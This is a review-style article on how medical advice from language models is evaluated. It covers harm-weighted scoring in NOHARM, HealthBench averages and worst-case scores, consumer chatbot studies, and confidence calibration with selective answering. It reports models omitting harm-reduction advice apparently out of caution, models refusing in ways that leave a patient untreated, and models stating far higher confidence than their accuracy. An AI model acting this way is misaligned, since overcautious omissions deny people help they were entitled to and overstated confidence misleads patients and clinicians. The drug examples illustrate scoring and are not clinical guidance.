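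Model judges do fairly well when they have a detailed checklist. On HealthBench, GPT-4.1 agreed with physicians about as often as physicians agreed with each other. In *LiveMedBench* (2026), scores from a checklist-based grader had a correlation of 0.54 with physicians' scores, compared with 0.26 for a general model judge. In *MedRealMM* (2026), which uses real online consultations from China, GPT-5 agreed with physicians more closely on whether a reply did something it shouldn't (0.92 on a scale where 1 is perfect) than on whether it did something it should (0.77). If that holds elsewhere, automatic marks are less reliable for omissions than for false or harmful statements.

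Agreeing with physicians as often as they agree with each other is also a modest standard when the physicians disagreed so often. A model judge may also share the errors of the model it is grading, in which case it will not mark them as false. The radiology models in SaFE-Scale, for example, often picked the same wrong option as one another.

### Why the count is not a measure of harm

Suppose the woman on lisinopril gets two replies. The first only tells her to stop taking it, and scores 100% because every claim in it is true. The second tells her to stop, call her doctor today and ask about labetalol, but it also gives the wrong year for lisinopril's approval. The second reply is much safer, but it scores lower, and under the strict rule the whole reply counts as a hallucination. A checklist with an item for the replacement drug would catch the first reply's omission. But if every item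 counts equally, as in MHB, a model loses as much for a trivial error as for telling someone having a heart attack to go to bed.

*The Hallucination Dependence Index* raises the same objection to using the share of supported claims as a measure, noting that two models can both score 87% and still differ in clinical safety. Lu and colleagues list the lack of a severity rating as one limitation of their test, and Allaf and Ozcan's three tiers are one way to add one.

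Models that hallucinate less can still give unsafe advice more often. *Addressing Benchmarking Gaps* found that models that reason before answering hallucinated more often overall than the others, with more logic and citation errors, but made unsafe recommendations in fewer cases (12.2% compared with 14%). The differences are small and could come from the choice of models.

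## Clinicians grading the harm in free-text advice

A checklist can reflect severity if, before anyone tests a model, specialists rate how much including or omitting each possible recommendation would harm a particular patient. Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues (2025), in *First, do NOHARM*, had specialists do this for 100 real consultations, then used the ratings to grade free-text advice from 45 language models, four commercial clinical tools and 101 doctors. Most of the severe errors were recommendations that the advice left out.

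### Real consultations and 4,249 possible actions

The cases come from Stanford Health Care, where a primary care doctor with a question about a patient can write to a specialist, who reads the record and replies without seeing the patient. The team started with 16,399 of these electronic consultations and chose ten in each of ten specialties, including cardiology, dermatology and neurology. They changed details such as exact ages and lab values to protect patients' identities. They kept a case only if every specialist who reviewed it approved both the case and its recommendations. The cases reflect much of the missing context and distracting detail of ordinary practice, though the team added a little clarifying information to some.

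To build a list of possible actions, the researchers asked eight models for good and bad recommendations on each case. This produced 17,278 suggestions, such as "start nitrofurantoin 100 mg twice a day for 5 days" for a urinary infection. Merging duplicates left 4,249 actions, or about 42 per case. Three physicians, at least two of them specialists, rated each action without seeing one another's ratings, which produced 12,747 ratings.

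The ratings run from 1 to 9 and reflect whether an action's expected benefit outweighs its expected harm. A 7, 8 or 9 means the doctor should take the action, and that leaving it out could cause mild, moderate or severe harm, respectively. A 3, 2 or 1 means the doctor should not take it, and that recommending it could cause mild, moderate or severe harm, respectively. Anything from 4 to 6 is uncertain and never counts as harmful. The scale has no natural place for an action that is obviously right but hardly matters.

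The three ratings fell within two points of each other for 95.5% of the appropriate and inappropriate actions. The two SaFE-Scale radiologists agreed much less often, but by a stricter standard. Here, ratings of 7, 8 and 9 count as agreement even though they stand for three different levels of harm. The team was stricter about severe harm, counting it only when all three physicians rated the harm as severe and otherwise downgrading it to moderate. The severe-harm rates are therefore probably on the low side.

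Software grades each reply, with one language model picking out the actions and matching them to the list, and another checking the result. On 1,410 test labels, the software agreed with three physicians about as well as the physicians agreed with each other (a kappa of 0.80 against 0.78). People still have to rate the actions for every new case, which is slow. *No-Harm-Jury* (2026) proposes having a jury of language models judge the harm as well.

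Scoring replies against the list can undercount or overcount omissions. All the actions on it came from models, so it may lack a vital step that all eight missed, and then no reply is marked down for leaving that step out. The software may also record an omission when a reply implied a step without stating it.

### One case through the scoring

Suppose the doctor treating the pregnant woman on lisinopril asks a model about her case. The ratings below are invented, but the weights come from Wu and colleagues, who count a moderate error as 8 mild errors and a severe error as 24.

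| Action | Rating | When it is an error | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop lisinopril | 9 | Left out (severe) | 24 |
| Start labetalol | 9 | Left out (severe) | 24 |
| Check kidney function | 8 | Left out (moderate) | 8 |
| Explain home blood pressure readings | 7 | Left out (mild) | 1 |
| Order a CT scan of the kidneys | 2 | Recommended (moderate) | 8 |
| Continue lisinopril | 1 | Recommended (severe) | 24 |

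The score combines two measures. *Precision* is the weighted share of the model's recommendations that are appropriate, so it falls with errors of commission. *Recall* is the weighted share of the appropriate actions that the model recommends, so it falls with omissions. The combined score, called F1, is

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

One model recommends stopping the lisinopril and checking the woman's kidney function. Both recommendations are appropriate, so precision is 100%. The appropriate actions have a total weight of 57 and the reply covers 32, so recall is 56% and F1 is 0.72. But the reply scores zero for the case because it leaves out a replacement drug, which is a severe error here, and any severe error reduces the score to zero.

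Another model's reply makes three recommendations: stop the lisinopril, start labetalol and order the CT scan. Its precision is 48/56, or 86%, its recall is 48/57, or 84%, and its F1 is 0.85. The scan would expose the fetus to radiation for no good reason, but that is only a moderate error, so the F1 stays at 0.85. This reply scores far higher than the one without a bad recommendation, and most obstetricians would probably agree with that ranking.

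The team picked the weights because small changes to them hardly altered the ranking of the models. The weights are not estimates of how much worse a severe error is for patients. The ranking is also nearly the same without the rule that gives zero for a severe error. The F1 score is therefore useful for comparing models, but a score of 0.85 can't be converted into an amount of harm. The share of cases with at least one severe error is easier to interpret.

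### How often the advice could do severe harm

The main analysis covers 20 recent models and the four clinical tools, which retrieve passages from medical references before answering. Each system answered the 100 cases and ten variants of each case, with physician-approved changes that should not affect the advice. The best system made a potentially severe error in 2.9% of cases and the worst in 24.6%, and more than 80% of the severe errors were omissions.

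The first version of the study, from December 2025, tested 31 models on the 100 original cases. It found a highest severe-harm rate of 22.2% and put the share of omissions at 76.6%. The models and cases both changed between versions, so the higher maximum in the later version doesn't mean that models have become more dangerous.

For comparison, the team assessed what would happen if the doctor did nothing, and found potential for severe harm in 37% of cases. Doing nothing omits every appropriate action, so 37% of cases should contain a step so vital that omitting it counts as a severe error. In the other 63%, a model could make a severe error only by recommending something dangerous. If four-fifths of the worst model's severe errors were omissions, it left out a vital step in about 20% of all cases, which is more than half of the cases that contained one. The best system left one out in at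 most 8% of those cases.

Across all the models, the more capable ones caused severe harm less often. In the December version, safety had a correlation of 0.61 to 0.64 with general AI benchmarks and tests of medical knowledge. But in the latest version, general capability had almost no relation to the severe-harm rate among the top half of models on each of six other benchmarks. MedQA scores have also risen close to the maximum, while the best NOHARM scores have improved only modestly.

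A hospital choosing between two strong models therefore can't learn much about severe errors from their leaderboard ranks. Further gains in capability may still make advice safer, though, because correlations nearly always shrink when we look only at the top of a range, as with height and success among professional basketball players. The test is also too small to separate the best models well. Results for variants of one case tend to be similar, so the 1,100 tasks carry about as much information as 120 to 180 independent ones. For a model with a true severe-harm rate of 5%, the margin of error is three or four percentage points either way, enough to hide real differences.

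The mix of severe errors also changes a little with capability. The odds that a severe error was an omission rose by about a third for each standard deviation drop in a model's F1. Omissions thus seem to fall somewhat faster than dangerous recommendations as models improve, though they are still the more common kind of severe error in nearly every model.

The four clinical tools had the lowest error rates, with no significant differences among them. This conflicts with the *Nature Medicine* study in which general models beat OpenEvidence and UpToDate Expert AI. How researchers access the products may explain some of the disagreement. Wu and colleagues sent their questions through the companies' programming interfaces. They also typed a subset of cases into the products by hand, and those scores were lower in every comparison they could make. The hand tests took place slightly earlier, so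 product updates may account for part of that gap.

A prompt that encouraged complete recommendations raised the general models' scores and lowered the clinical tools' scores, but the clinical tools still scored higher. So the general models had been leaving out some steps they could have supplied, much as GPT-5 flagged most invented details only when prompted.

### Why a missing step is the hardest error to see

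A reader can catch a wrong dose by looking it up, but a missing drug leaves nothing to look up. Links to sources don't help, because they can support every sentence in a reply that still omits the drug. The reader has to recall the missing step unaided, which is harder than recognising a wrong item on a list. A doctor who writes to a specialist usually does so because she doesn't know all the steps.

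*The risks of AI-generated health advice* (2026), an editorial in the journal *eClinicalMedicine*, cites a study of four chatbots that left out emergency precautions related to miscarriage. A woman could read an accurate and sympathetic account of miscarriage without realising that it should have told her when to call an ambulance. The chatbots also suggested that heartburn was probably harmless without considering the person's medical history. It is even harder for a patient to notice that a chatbot should have asked about their history.

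Models sometimes omit advice for reasons other than lack of knowledge. *IatroBench* (2026) scores the harm from omissions on a scale from 0 to 4. On ten "golden hour" scenarios, emergencies in which early treatment matters most, GPT-5.2 averaged 0.7 and Claude Opus 0.5. On nine scenarios about harm reduction, which means making a risky activity less dangerous for someone who will do it anyway, Claude Opus averaged 0.7 but GPT-5.2 averaged 1.8, including the maximum of 4 on one scenario. Llama 4 averaged above 2 on both sets. Since GPT-5.2 did well on emergencies, it probably had much of the medical knowledge that the harm reduction scenarios required, so caution about the topic may explain its omissions there. Most of the scores are based on a single reply, so the averages are rough.

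Readers can spot an omission much more easily when they compare two answers side by side. A drug listed in just one of them stands out, and they then only have to judge whether it belongs there.

### Review by a second model

Wu and colleagues tested this idea with teams of models. In the simplest arrangement, a model reviewed and revised its own answer. In a chain, a second model received the case with the first model's full answer and revised it. In a parallel team, several models answered separately and another combined their answers.

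A well-chosen team of models did better than general models working alone, but some teams did worse than their best member. The results depended on the models' order and relative strength. All the highest-scoring teams ended with GPT-5.5, one of the strongest models in the study. This makes sense because the last model determines what stays in the final answer, and a weak one can remove good advice or let a bad suggestion through. Weaker models worsened DeepSeek-R1's results in much the same way in SaFE-Scale's votes.

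A hospital considering such a team of models should compare it with the team's strongest member, not the average model, since much of the apparent gain could come from simply using GPT-5.5. Even then, the top few of many combinations will owe some of their lead to luck. Review can add a missing step only if the second model produces it, so pairing models with the same omissions will help little.

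### Doctors who passed over good advice

The same study includes a randomised trial with 101 American doctors, mostly in internal, family and emergency medicine. Each wrote management plans for six of the cases. For two cases, they could use web search and standard reference works but no AI. For another two, they had a chat window with GPT-5.4. For the other two, they could use anything, including ChatGPT and commercial clinical tools. The order varied from doctor to doctor, and the software graded all 606 plans against the same expert ratings it used for the models' answers.

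Plans were better in both conditions that allowed AI. The difference was larger between plans for which doctors actually used AI and plans for which they didn't, but this comparison is weaker evidence because the doctors chose when to use it. Those who did may have been more skilled or had easier cases.

The improvement was modest, and doctors with AI still scored below many of the models working alone. They frequently left out valuable recommendations that GPT-5.4 had given them. Those who used the chat window typically sent one message per case, and sending more was not associated with a better plan. Doctors also recommended appropriate actions that GPT-5.4 had missed. If they had kept their own plans and added the model's good suggestions, the combined plans would have outperformed both the doctors and the model.

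That last calculation relies on hindsight, because it adds the suggestions that specialists had rated as valuable, but a doctor reading the chat would have to pick them out from the rest. A doctor who ignores a suggestion may also have a reason that the rating scale doesn't capture. Still, the trial is good evidence that a vital step can appear in the model's answer but be missing from the patient's plan. When that happens, a fall in the model's error rate will reduce harm by less than we would expect. Trials in which researchers plant wrong advice test for the opposite failure, in which doctors accept too much.

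Some of the gap between doctors and models probably reflects the length of their replies. Longer replies cover more of the listed actions, which raises their recall. The researchers lowered recall for replies longer than about 1,570 characters, but longer replies still scored better after the correction. A busy doctor who writes "switch to labetalol" may assume the reader knows to stop the lisinopril, and the software could mark the missing instruction as an omission. Doctors and models received nearly identical instructions, which makes the comparison fairer but doesn't remove this problem.

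### Harmful compared with what

Doing nothing was worse than following any of the models, despite severe errors in a quarter of cases. The worst model's severe-harm rate was about a third lower than that of inaction, and the best system's was about 92% lower. Wu and colleagues therefore argue that we learn little from a harm rate until we know what would have happened without the model. For a patient with a rash and a four-month wait for a dermatologist, the question is whether following the advice is better than doing nothing during the wait.

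They are right, but inaction is a weak comparison because all of these patients had a doctor who was worried enough to write to a specialist. A more useful comparison is with a generalist who has ordinary reference works and no AI, and the best models beat that too. Even allowing for the advantage of longer answers, this is a serious argument for letting generalists consult a strong model when no specialist is available. It is also a reason not to treat any fixed harm rate, such as 5%, as safe enough everywhere. That rate may be too high where good doctors are easy to reach, while a much higher one could still be an improvement where the alternative is no care.

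The comparison doesn't extend to every use. Specialists set the standard in this test, so it can't show that a model could replace them. Doctors wrote the questions and included test results and a relevant history, while a patient at home would supply much less. The cases were also puzzling but rarely urgent outpatient problems, so the rates may not apply to hospital wards or to simple complaints.

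A model with a lower average harm rate also isn't necessarily safer for every patient. A generalist and a model could both make severe errors in 10% of cases, but in different ones. Some patients would then be worse off with the model, and much would depend on whether a doctor reading its advice caught the new errors.

### What the average hides in HealthBench

HealthBench, the OpenAI test that MHB adapted, reports an average score and also has two subsets. The Decoder's *OpenAI says its latest models outperform doctors in medical benchmark* describes them as a Hard set of 1,000 especially difficult conversations and a Consensus set that keeps only highly validated criteria, which at least two physicians had to endorse. Scores that OpenAI published for some of its older models show how much the choice of set matters:

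| Model | All conversations | Hard | Consensus |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 32.0% | 0.0% | 88.7% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 42.5% | 10.8% | 82.6% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 57.6% | 30.0% | 90.0% |
| o3 | 59.8% | 31.6% | 92.8% |

The small open model gpt-oss-20b scores more than ten points higher than GPT-4o overall, but it falls short on 17.4% of the Consensus set, the measure on which physicians agreed most, compared with 11.3% for GPT-4o. The other two models improved on GPT-4o in every column, so this is an exception, but it shows that a developer can raise a model's average score while making it less reliable at meeting the most widely accepted requirements.

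An average can also hide how much a model's answers vary from one attempt to the next. HealthBench measures this with *worst-of-k* scoring. The model answers each question *k* times, and the final score is the average of each question's lowest score.

Two models can both average 60% and still differ in their worst-of-5 scores. Suppose one scores 60% every time, while the other has an 80% chance of scoring 75% on each attempt and a 20% chance of scoring 0%. With *k* = 5, the steady model still gets 60%. The erratic one avoids a zero on all five attempts only 33% of the time (0.8 to the fifth power), so its worst-of-5 score is about 25%. If a reply that scores zero is dangerous and one that scores 60% is merely incomplete, the erratic model will hurt more people, even though the two averages are the same.

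A worst-of-5 score helps reveal rare failures, but it doesn't reflect the typical patient's experience, because each patient normally gets only one answer. If a model gives a dangerous reply to a question 2% of the time, a tester who asks once will almost certainly miss it, while one who asks 16 times has a 28% chance of seeing it at least once. According to the editorial in *The risks of AI-generated health advice*, more than 230 million people a week use ChatGPT for health and wellness advice, so even rare dangerous replies will reach some people.

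*Reasoning LLMs in the Medical Domain* (2025), a survey, reports that worst-case scores on HealthBench were about a third lower than average scores. It also reports that models remained unreliable at handling emergencies and asking for missing context, even though the best average score had doubled within a year. Newer models, especially GPT-4.1, did make fewer worst-case errors than their predecessors. NOHARM has a similar measure, which is each model's lowest score across rewordings of the same case. All models scored lower on this measure, and the weaker ones lost a larger share of their score. These results suggest that more capable models are also more consistent, though even a strong model's average score overstates how well it does in the worst case.

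Worst-of-k scoring misses dangerous answers that a model gives every time, because the model's worst score then equals its average and it looks perfectly reliable. Most of the confident high-risk errors in SaFE-Scale were of this kind. Finding them requires a criterion that penalises the particular answer heavily, as NOHARM's severe ratings do.

OpenAI followed up in 2026 with HealthBench Professional, which tests models on real chats with clinicians. GPT-5.4 outscored physicians who had unlimited time and web access, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI says its new ChatGPT for Clinicians outperforms doctors on clinical tasks*. That fits the NOHARM trial, in which doctors using the same model did worse than many models on their own. Two quite different tests thus indicate that the best models now write better plans than most doctors. As with NOHARM, a better average score doesn't show how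 bad the remaining errors are.

### Fifty questions for five consumer chatbots

Patients mostly use ordinary chatbots, and they often ask about diet or supplements. In a study published in *BMJ Open* in April 2026, researchers asked each of five chatbots (ChatGPT, Gemini, Grok, Meta AI and DeepSeek) 50 questions about cancer, vaccines, stem cells, nutrition and athletic performance. Two experts in each field rated the replies, according to CIDRAP's *AI chatbots provide poor answers to medical questions half the time*.

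The experts counted a reply as problematic if it could plausibly lead a lay reader who followed it without professional guidance to an ineffective treatment or to harm. They also looked for false balance, in which a chatbot presents scientific and unscientific claims as equally respectable. They judged 30% of the replies somewhat problematic and 19.6% highly problematic. Under these definitions, a highly problematic reply may be much less dangerous than a severe error in NOHARM, so the 19.6% and the 24.6% are not comparable.

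Open-ended prompts, which typically asked for a list, produced 40 of the 49 highly problematic replies. Closed prompts, which often had one correct answer, produced the other nine. A chatbot asked for a list of treatments may well add a few that don't work. The difference between the two kinds of prompt is another reason to doubt that scores on multiple-choice exams carry over to the questions patients ask.

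The chatbots did best on vaccines and cancer and worst on nutrition and athletic performance. Perhaps their training text contains more corrections of vaccine and cancer myths than of claims about supplements. The chatbots differed little overall. BMJ Group's *Half of answers to evidence based questions “somewhat” or “highly” problematic* reports that 29 of Grok's 50 replies were highly problematic, but that would leave only 20 such replies for the other four chatbots combined, so the 29 probably includes the somewhat problematic ones.

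Almost none of this would have been obvious to a reader. The chatbots answered confidently, with few caveats, and refused only two of the 250 questions. Both refusals came from Meta AI. The references were also poor, with a median completeness score of 40%, and no chatbot produced a fully accurate reference list.

The 50% figure is probably too high for everyday questions, as BMJ Group acknowledges, because the researchers designed their prompts to push the chatbots towards misinformation or bad advice. They also ran the test in February 2025, and the chatbots have changed a great deal since then. The study also didn't grade answers from the sources people would otherwise use to find out whether a supplement builds muscle, such as a search engine, a friend at the gym or the shop that sells it.

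## Whether a model's confidence warns of its errors

The chatbots in the *BMJ Open* study answered almost everything in the same assured tone, so the tone did not help anyone find the bad answers. A confidence score might do better. If a model gave lower scores to its wrong answers, a patient could double-check those answers, or a program could pass them to a doctor. This could catch even errors that read like sound medicine, because nobody would have to spot the error in the text. In practice, the scores give some warning, but many wrong answers score as high as right ones.

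### Where the number comes from

The simplest way to get a confidence rating from a model is to show it its answer in a second prompt and ask how confident it is, from 0 to 100. The model generates this number in the same way as the rest of its text.

Another method is to read the token probabilities. On a multiple-choice question, the model calculates a probability for each letter before it picks one, and a developer can look these up if the model's provider allows it. Some providers don't, so Machcha, Yerra and colleagues (2026) had to leave OpenAI's reasoning models out of part of their study, *Knowing When to Abstain*. Decision models, such as TypeSafe AI's Jev, choose among fixed options and return a probability for each one.

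Repeated sampling, which SaFE-Scale used, works with any model but multiplies the cost.

All three methods are easiest to use when the answer is a single letter. In free text, "stop the lisinopril" and "discontinue your ACE inhibitor" give the same advice in different words, so someone has to sort the replies by meaning first. A confidence score also applies only to what the answer contains. A model could correctly advise a pregnant woman to stop lisinopril, with 99% confidence, but not mention that she needs another drug. Confidence scores are therefore unlikely to catch many omissions, and omissions made up most of the severe errors in NOHARM.

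### Calibration and discrimination

The usual measure of calibration is the *expected calibration error* (ECE). Researchers sort the answers into groups by confidence, such as 80–90% and 90–100%, and compare each group's average confidence with the share of its answers that are right:

ECE = Σ (*n*ₘ / *n*) × |accuracyₘ − confidenceₘ|

Here *n*ₘ is the number of answers in group *m*, and *n* is the total. An ECE of 0.10 means that confidence and accuracy differ by ten percentage points on average.

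The *Brier score* works on single answers:

Brier score = (1/*n*) × Σ (*pᵢ* − *yᵢ*)²

The model's confidence in answer *i* is *pᵢ*, and *yᵢ* is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if wrong. At 90% confidence, a right answer adds 0.01 to the sum and a wrong one adds 0.81, so lower scores are better.

*Discrimination* is whether wrong answers get lower confidence than right ones. Its usual measure is the AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with a tie counting as half. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect.

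A model can have a good AUROC and a poor ECE, or the reverse. *Decision and System One models in rheumatology* (2026) found that Microsoft-Decision-1 was badly overconfident, with an ECE of 0.331, but had an AUROC of 0.811. A hospital could correct for this overconfidence by checking past answers, which might show that answers given 90% confidence are right about 60% of the time. The same correction wouldn't help with a model that gives every answer 95% confidence and is right 95% of the time. Its ECE is zero, but its AUROC is 0.5, so its scores can't help anyone find the 5% of answers that are wrong.

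### A calibrated model with dangerous errors

Even a model that does reasonably well on both measures can give its dangerous errors high confidence. For example, a model might answer 1,000 questions, 800 with a confidence of 95% and 200 with a confidence of 60%. If 760 answers in the first group and 120 in the second are right, its ECE is zero, its Brier score is 0.086 and its AUROC is 0.77. But if 30 of its 120 errors are dangerous and all 30 are in the 95% group, a hospital that shows only the answers in that group will remove 80 errors and still show every dangerous one.

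| | All answers | Only answers at 95% |
|---|---|---|
| Answers shown | 1,000 | 800 |
| Right | 880 (88%) | 760 (95%) |
| Wrong but not dangerous | 90 | 10 |
| Dangerous | 30 | 30 |

Accuracy rises from 88% to 95% and two-thirds of the errors disappear, but all the dangerous ones remain. If the dangerous errors had been in the 60% group instead, the same rule would have removed them all. The ECE, Brier score and AUROC would be identical in both cases because, like accuracy, they treat all errors alike. To tell the two cases apart, researchers have to record both confidence and severity. SaFE-Scale recorded both and found only a small gap in confidence between high-risk errors and correct answers.

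### What models report when asked

In *Calibration of Self-Reported Confidence and Accuracy of Large Language Models*, Boie, Reis and colleagues (2026) asked six models to rate their confidence in their answers to 2,000 questions from MedMCQA, the Indian exam collection, with 100 questions from each of 20 specialties.

| Model | Accuracy | ECE |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 91.1% | 0.063 |
| Gemini 2.5 | 90.4% | 0.094 |
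| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 88.6% | 0.060 |
| GPT-5-mini | 88.6% | 0.091 |
| GPT-4o | 85.7% | 0.127 |
| GPT-5-nano | 84.6% | 0.092 |

Gemini was the second most accurate model but only fifth for calibration, so a hospital can't assume that a model with a good exam score is also well calibrated. Calibration varied more by specialty than by model. Average expected calibration error (ECE) was 0.041 for skin disease and 0.141 for social and preventive medicine, where the models were consistently overconfident. Small differences between models mean little, because with only 100 questions per specialty, even a perfectly calibrated model would get an ECE of a few hundredths by chance.

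An ECE of 0.10 does not show how often a model is confidently wrong. A model that always reports 70% confidence and is right 60% of the time has that ECE without being very confident about anything. The ECE therefore does not support Boie and colleagues' conclusion that a value of 0.10 translates into a confidently wrong recommendation at least once in ten decisions. Their study also did not calculate an AUROC, so it does not show how well the confidence scores separate right answers from wrong ones.

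In *Patient-Facing Radiology Communication with LLMs*, Shin, Park and colleagues (2026) generated 2,000 questions that patients might ask about 200 real radiology reports. GPT-4o mini, Grok and Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered each question twice, once with the patient's age, sex, race and insurance and once without, and rated their confidence from 1 to 10. The correlation between confidence and answer quality never exceeded 0.124. Grok rated its confidence 10 on 69.2% of its answers, and the other two rated theirs 9 on most.

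A patient who trusted only answers with a confidence of 8 or higher would have received faulty answers at almost the same rate as one who trusted every answer. For GPT-4o mini, 16.1% of its high-confidence answers were faulty, the same as for all its answers. For Claude the rate fell from 6.2% to 5.9%, and for Grok from 5.1% to 5.0%. Of the three models' 146 clinically significant errors, 129 (88.4%) were made with a confidence of 8 or higher.

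The low correlation may be partly due to grading mistakes. Gemini 2.5 Flash graded the answers, and radiologists checked a random sample of 1,200. They judged 102 of the answers that Gemini had marked as ambiguous to be accurate. Gemini marked down only about 9% of all answers, or roughly 110 in a sample of that size, so most of the faults it recorded may not have been real, and no confidence score could have predicted the false ones. The grades for clinically significant errors are probably more reliable, because when Gemini was too strict, it mostly marked good answers as ambiguous.

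Claude's confidence scores were also a better guide to these serious errors than the correlation suggests. The published rates imply that Claude scored its confidence below 8 on only about 3% of its answers, but those answers included 10 of its 26 clinically significant errors. A low score was therefore a useful warning, though the other 16 errors had scores of 8 or higher.

### Token probabilities and newer models

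*Token Probabilities to Mitigate Large Language Models Overconfidence in Answering Medical Questions* (Bentegeac, Le Guellec and colleagues, 2025) compared two kinds of confidence in nine models on 2,522 US exam questions. For distinguishing correct answers from wrong ones, a model's stated confidence had an AUROC between about 0.5 and 0.7, while the probability it gave its chosen letter had one between 0.7 and 0.87. The models' internal probabilities therefore held information about likely errors that was mostly missing from the confidence they stated.

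For GPT-4o, the most accurate of the nine models, the best cut-off on token probability caught 87% of the errors, and 98% of the answers above it were right. The best cut-off on stated confidence caught 74% of the errors. Both cut-offs look slightly better than they are because the researchers chose and tested them on the same questions.

Both kinds of confidence distinguished correct answers from wrong ones better in the more accurate models. This suggests that the remaining errors may become easier to flag as errors become rarer. Results for GPT-6 Sol, a much newer OpenAI model, fit this pattern. *Jev in Medicine* (Madrid-García and Merino-Barbancho, 2026) reports an AUROC of 0.80 for the model's stated probabilities on exam questions and 0.77 on difficult diagnostic cases. The comparison is rough because the questions differ from those in the earlier study.

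Newer models better distinguish their right answers from their wrong ones, but they still report very high confidence. On the exam questions, GPT-6 Sol's average stated probability was 97%, while its accuracy was 83%. Outside medicine, *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026) tested models from six companies and found that 72% of their wrong answers came with a stated confidence of 80 or more. Anthropic's Fable 5 was fairly well calibrated, but GPT-5.6 Sol reported a confidence of about 98 and was right about 82% of the time.

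### Patients unlike the ones in the tests

A model's confidence matters most when a case is unlike those its developers checked. In *Overcoming the overconfidence problem* (Managed Healthcare Executive, 2026), Maximin Lange, a researcher at King's College London, describes his team giving models such cases. A careful clinician would have asked for more information, but the models gave fluent recommendations with the same numeric confidence as for a textbook case.

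*When Confidence Fails* (2026) measured a problem similar to the one in Lange's anecdote. The researchers added increasingly strong signs of uncertainty to medical questions. GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini stayed overconfident by about the same amount throughout. Mistral was right about half the time, with confidence close to 100%. GPT-5 was the exception, with confidence slightly below its accuracy.

Lange and an international group led from MIT built BODHI, a framework to make models more cautious. According to MIT News' *How to create “humble” AI*, the model first rates its own certainty. If its confidence exceeds what the evidence supports, it can ask for a test or more patient history, or suggest a specialist. In a trial on 200 cases from HealthBench's Hard set, Arslan and colleagues report that the share of replies with an appropriate clarifying question rose from 7.8% to 97.3% for GPT-4.1-mini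 and from zero to 73.5% for GPT-4o-mini.

Overall quality rose by 16.6 percentage points for the first model but only 2.2 for the second, so asking more questions did not always improve the advice much. A model that asks a question in 97% of its replies may collect useful facts, but readers can no longer use its questions to identify unreliable answers.

### Withholding the uncertain answers

Developers can use confidence scores for *selective answering*, in which a program shows only the answers above some threshold and withholds the rest. Two numbers describe the result:

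coverage = answers shown / all questions

selective risk = wrong answers shown / answers shown

Raising the threshold usually lowers both selective risk and coverage. Plotting one against the other for every threshold gives the risk–coverage curve, which shows the error rate among answered questions at each level of coverage. Luo, Wu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Aligning Language Models with Selective Prediction* that good calibration is neither necessary nor sufficient for a good curve, which depends on right answers ranking above wrong ones in confidence. They trained models to rank answers this way by penalizing wrong answers more the higher they ranked in confidence, and got better curves than by training for accuracy or calibration.

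*Uncertainty-Aware Selective Prediction in Brain-Tumour MRI Classification* describes a model that classified 1,000 brain scans and got 34 wrong. The researchers' rule for withholding low-confidence answers held back 18, of which 12 were wrong and only six were right. However, the other 22 errors passed as confident.

Madrid-García and Merino-Barbancho's results show the effect of raising the threshold. They used MetaMedQA, a set of 1,373 exam questions, some of which have no correct answer. The counts below are calculated from their published rates.

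| Model and rule | Answers shown | Wrong answers shown | Right answers withheld |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Sol, no threshold | 1,373 | 237 | 0 |
| GPT-6 Sol, 0.9 or more | 1,280 | 180 | 36 |
| GPT-6 Sol, about half the questions | 725 | 42 | 453 |
| Jev, no threshold | 1,373 | 346 | 0 |
| Jev, 0.9 or more | 726 | 48 | 349 |

A confidence threshold of 0.9 removed 57 of GPT-6 Sol's errors, but the other 76% passed it. To reduce the remaining errors to 42, the program had to withhold nearly half of all answers, and this second step withheld three right answers for every error it removed.

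Jev's probabilities were better calibrated than GPT-6 Sol's, and only 14% of Jev's errors passed the 0.9 threshold. GPT-6 Sol was more overconfident, but it still made slightly fewer errors when both models answered about half the questions, because its overall accuracy was higher.

The same confidence threshold can also leave very different error rates. When Freyer and colleagues tested 13 decision models on MedQA, the error rate among answers with a confidence of 0.9 or more ranged from 1.7% to 12.8% across models. The rate depends on the questions too. Jev was wrong on 6.6% of such answers on MetaMedQA but 24.1% on DiagnosisArena, a set of difficult published cases. A clinic that chose its threshold on exam questions and then used it for patients who were hard to diagnose would accept far more wrong answers than it expected.

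### Questions that nobody can answer

Of GPT-6 Sol's 237 errors on MetaMedQA, 148 were on questions where the right choice was "I don't know or cannot answer", either because the question was faulty or because it concerned an organ that does not exist. There were 162 such questions, and GPT-6 Sol chose that option for only 8.6% of them. On the questions with a proper medical answer, it was right 94.6% of the time. Its high rate of confident errors is therefore partly due to the test's design, much as in the studies that planted a false detail.

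Performance on unanswerable questions may also be fairly easy to improve. The models had no warning that some questions were unanswerable. In an earlier study of the same test, GPT-4o chose "I don't know" for 3.7% of the unanswerable questions without a warning and for 44–52% with one. The marking schemes that reward a guess over a blank answer may be one reason models need the warning.

Machcha and colleagues studied a more ordinary problem: questions that lack a fact the answer depends on. They had GPT-4.1-mini remove key details from exam questions and gave models an explicit option to abstain. Human reviewers judged that abstaining was right in 77.6% of a sample of these questions. When a model abstained, the reviewers agreed 71% of the time, but it abstained on only 13% of the questions where they thought it should. These percentages are rough, since they would fit a sample of just 49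 questions with seven abstentions.

Adding the option to abstain made more difference than using a larger model or asking for step-by-step reasoning. Models that reasoned before answering abstained slightly less. *Performance of Large Language Models in Numerical Versus Semantic Medical Knowledge* also gave models an "I don't know" option and found no significant correlation between how often they answered and how accurate they were, so answer rate is a poor guide to a model's knowledge of the subject.

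### What patients lose when a model declines

Withholding an answer does no good by itself, because in a clinic a doctor then has to deal with the question. If GPT-6 Sol answered about half of the MetaMedQA questions, doctors would get the other 648, including 453 that the model would have answered correctly. Doctors who see that most of the withheld answers were correct may also start to accept them without checking.

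At home there may be no doctor to take over. If the pregnant woman on lisinopril gets only "I can't advise on this", she may well keep taking the tablets, as the plausible but wrong reply advised. In NOHARM, doing nothing was riskier than following even the worst model. A more useful cautious reply would warn her that some blood pressure drugs can harm a baby and advise her to ring her doctor today. A model can have high confidence in that advice even when it has low confidence about which drug should replace the lisinopril.

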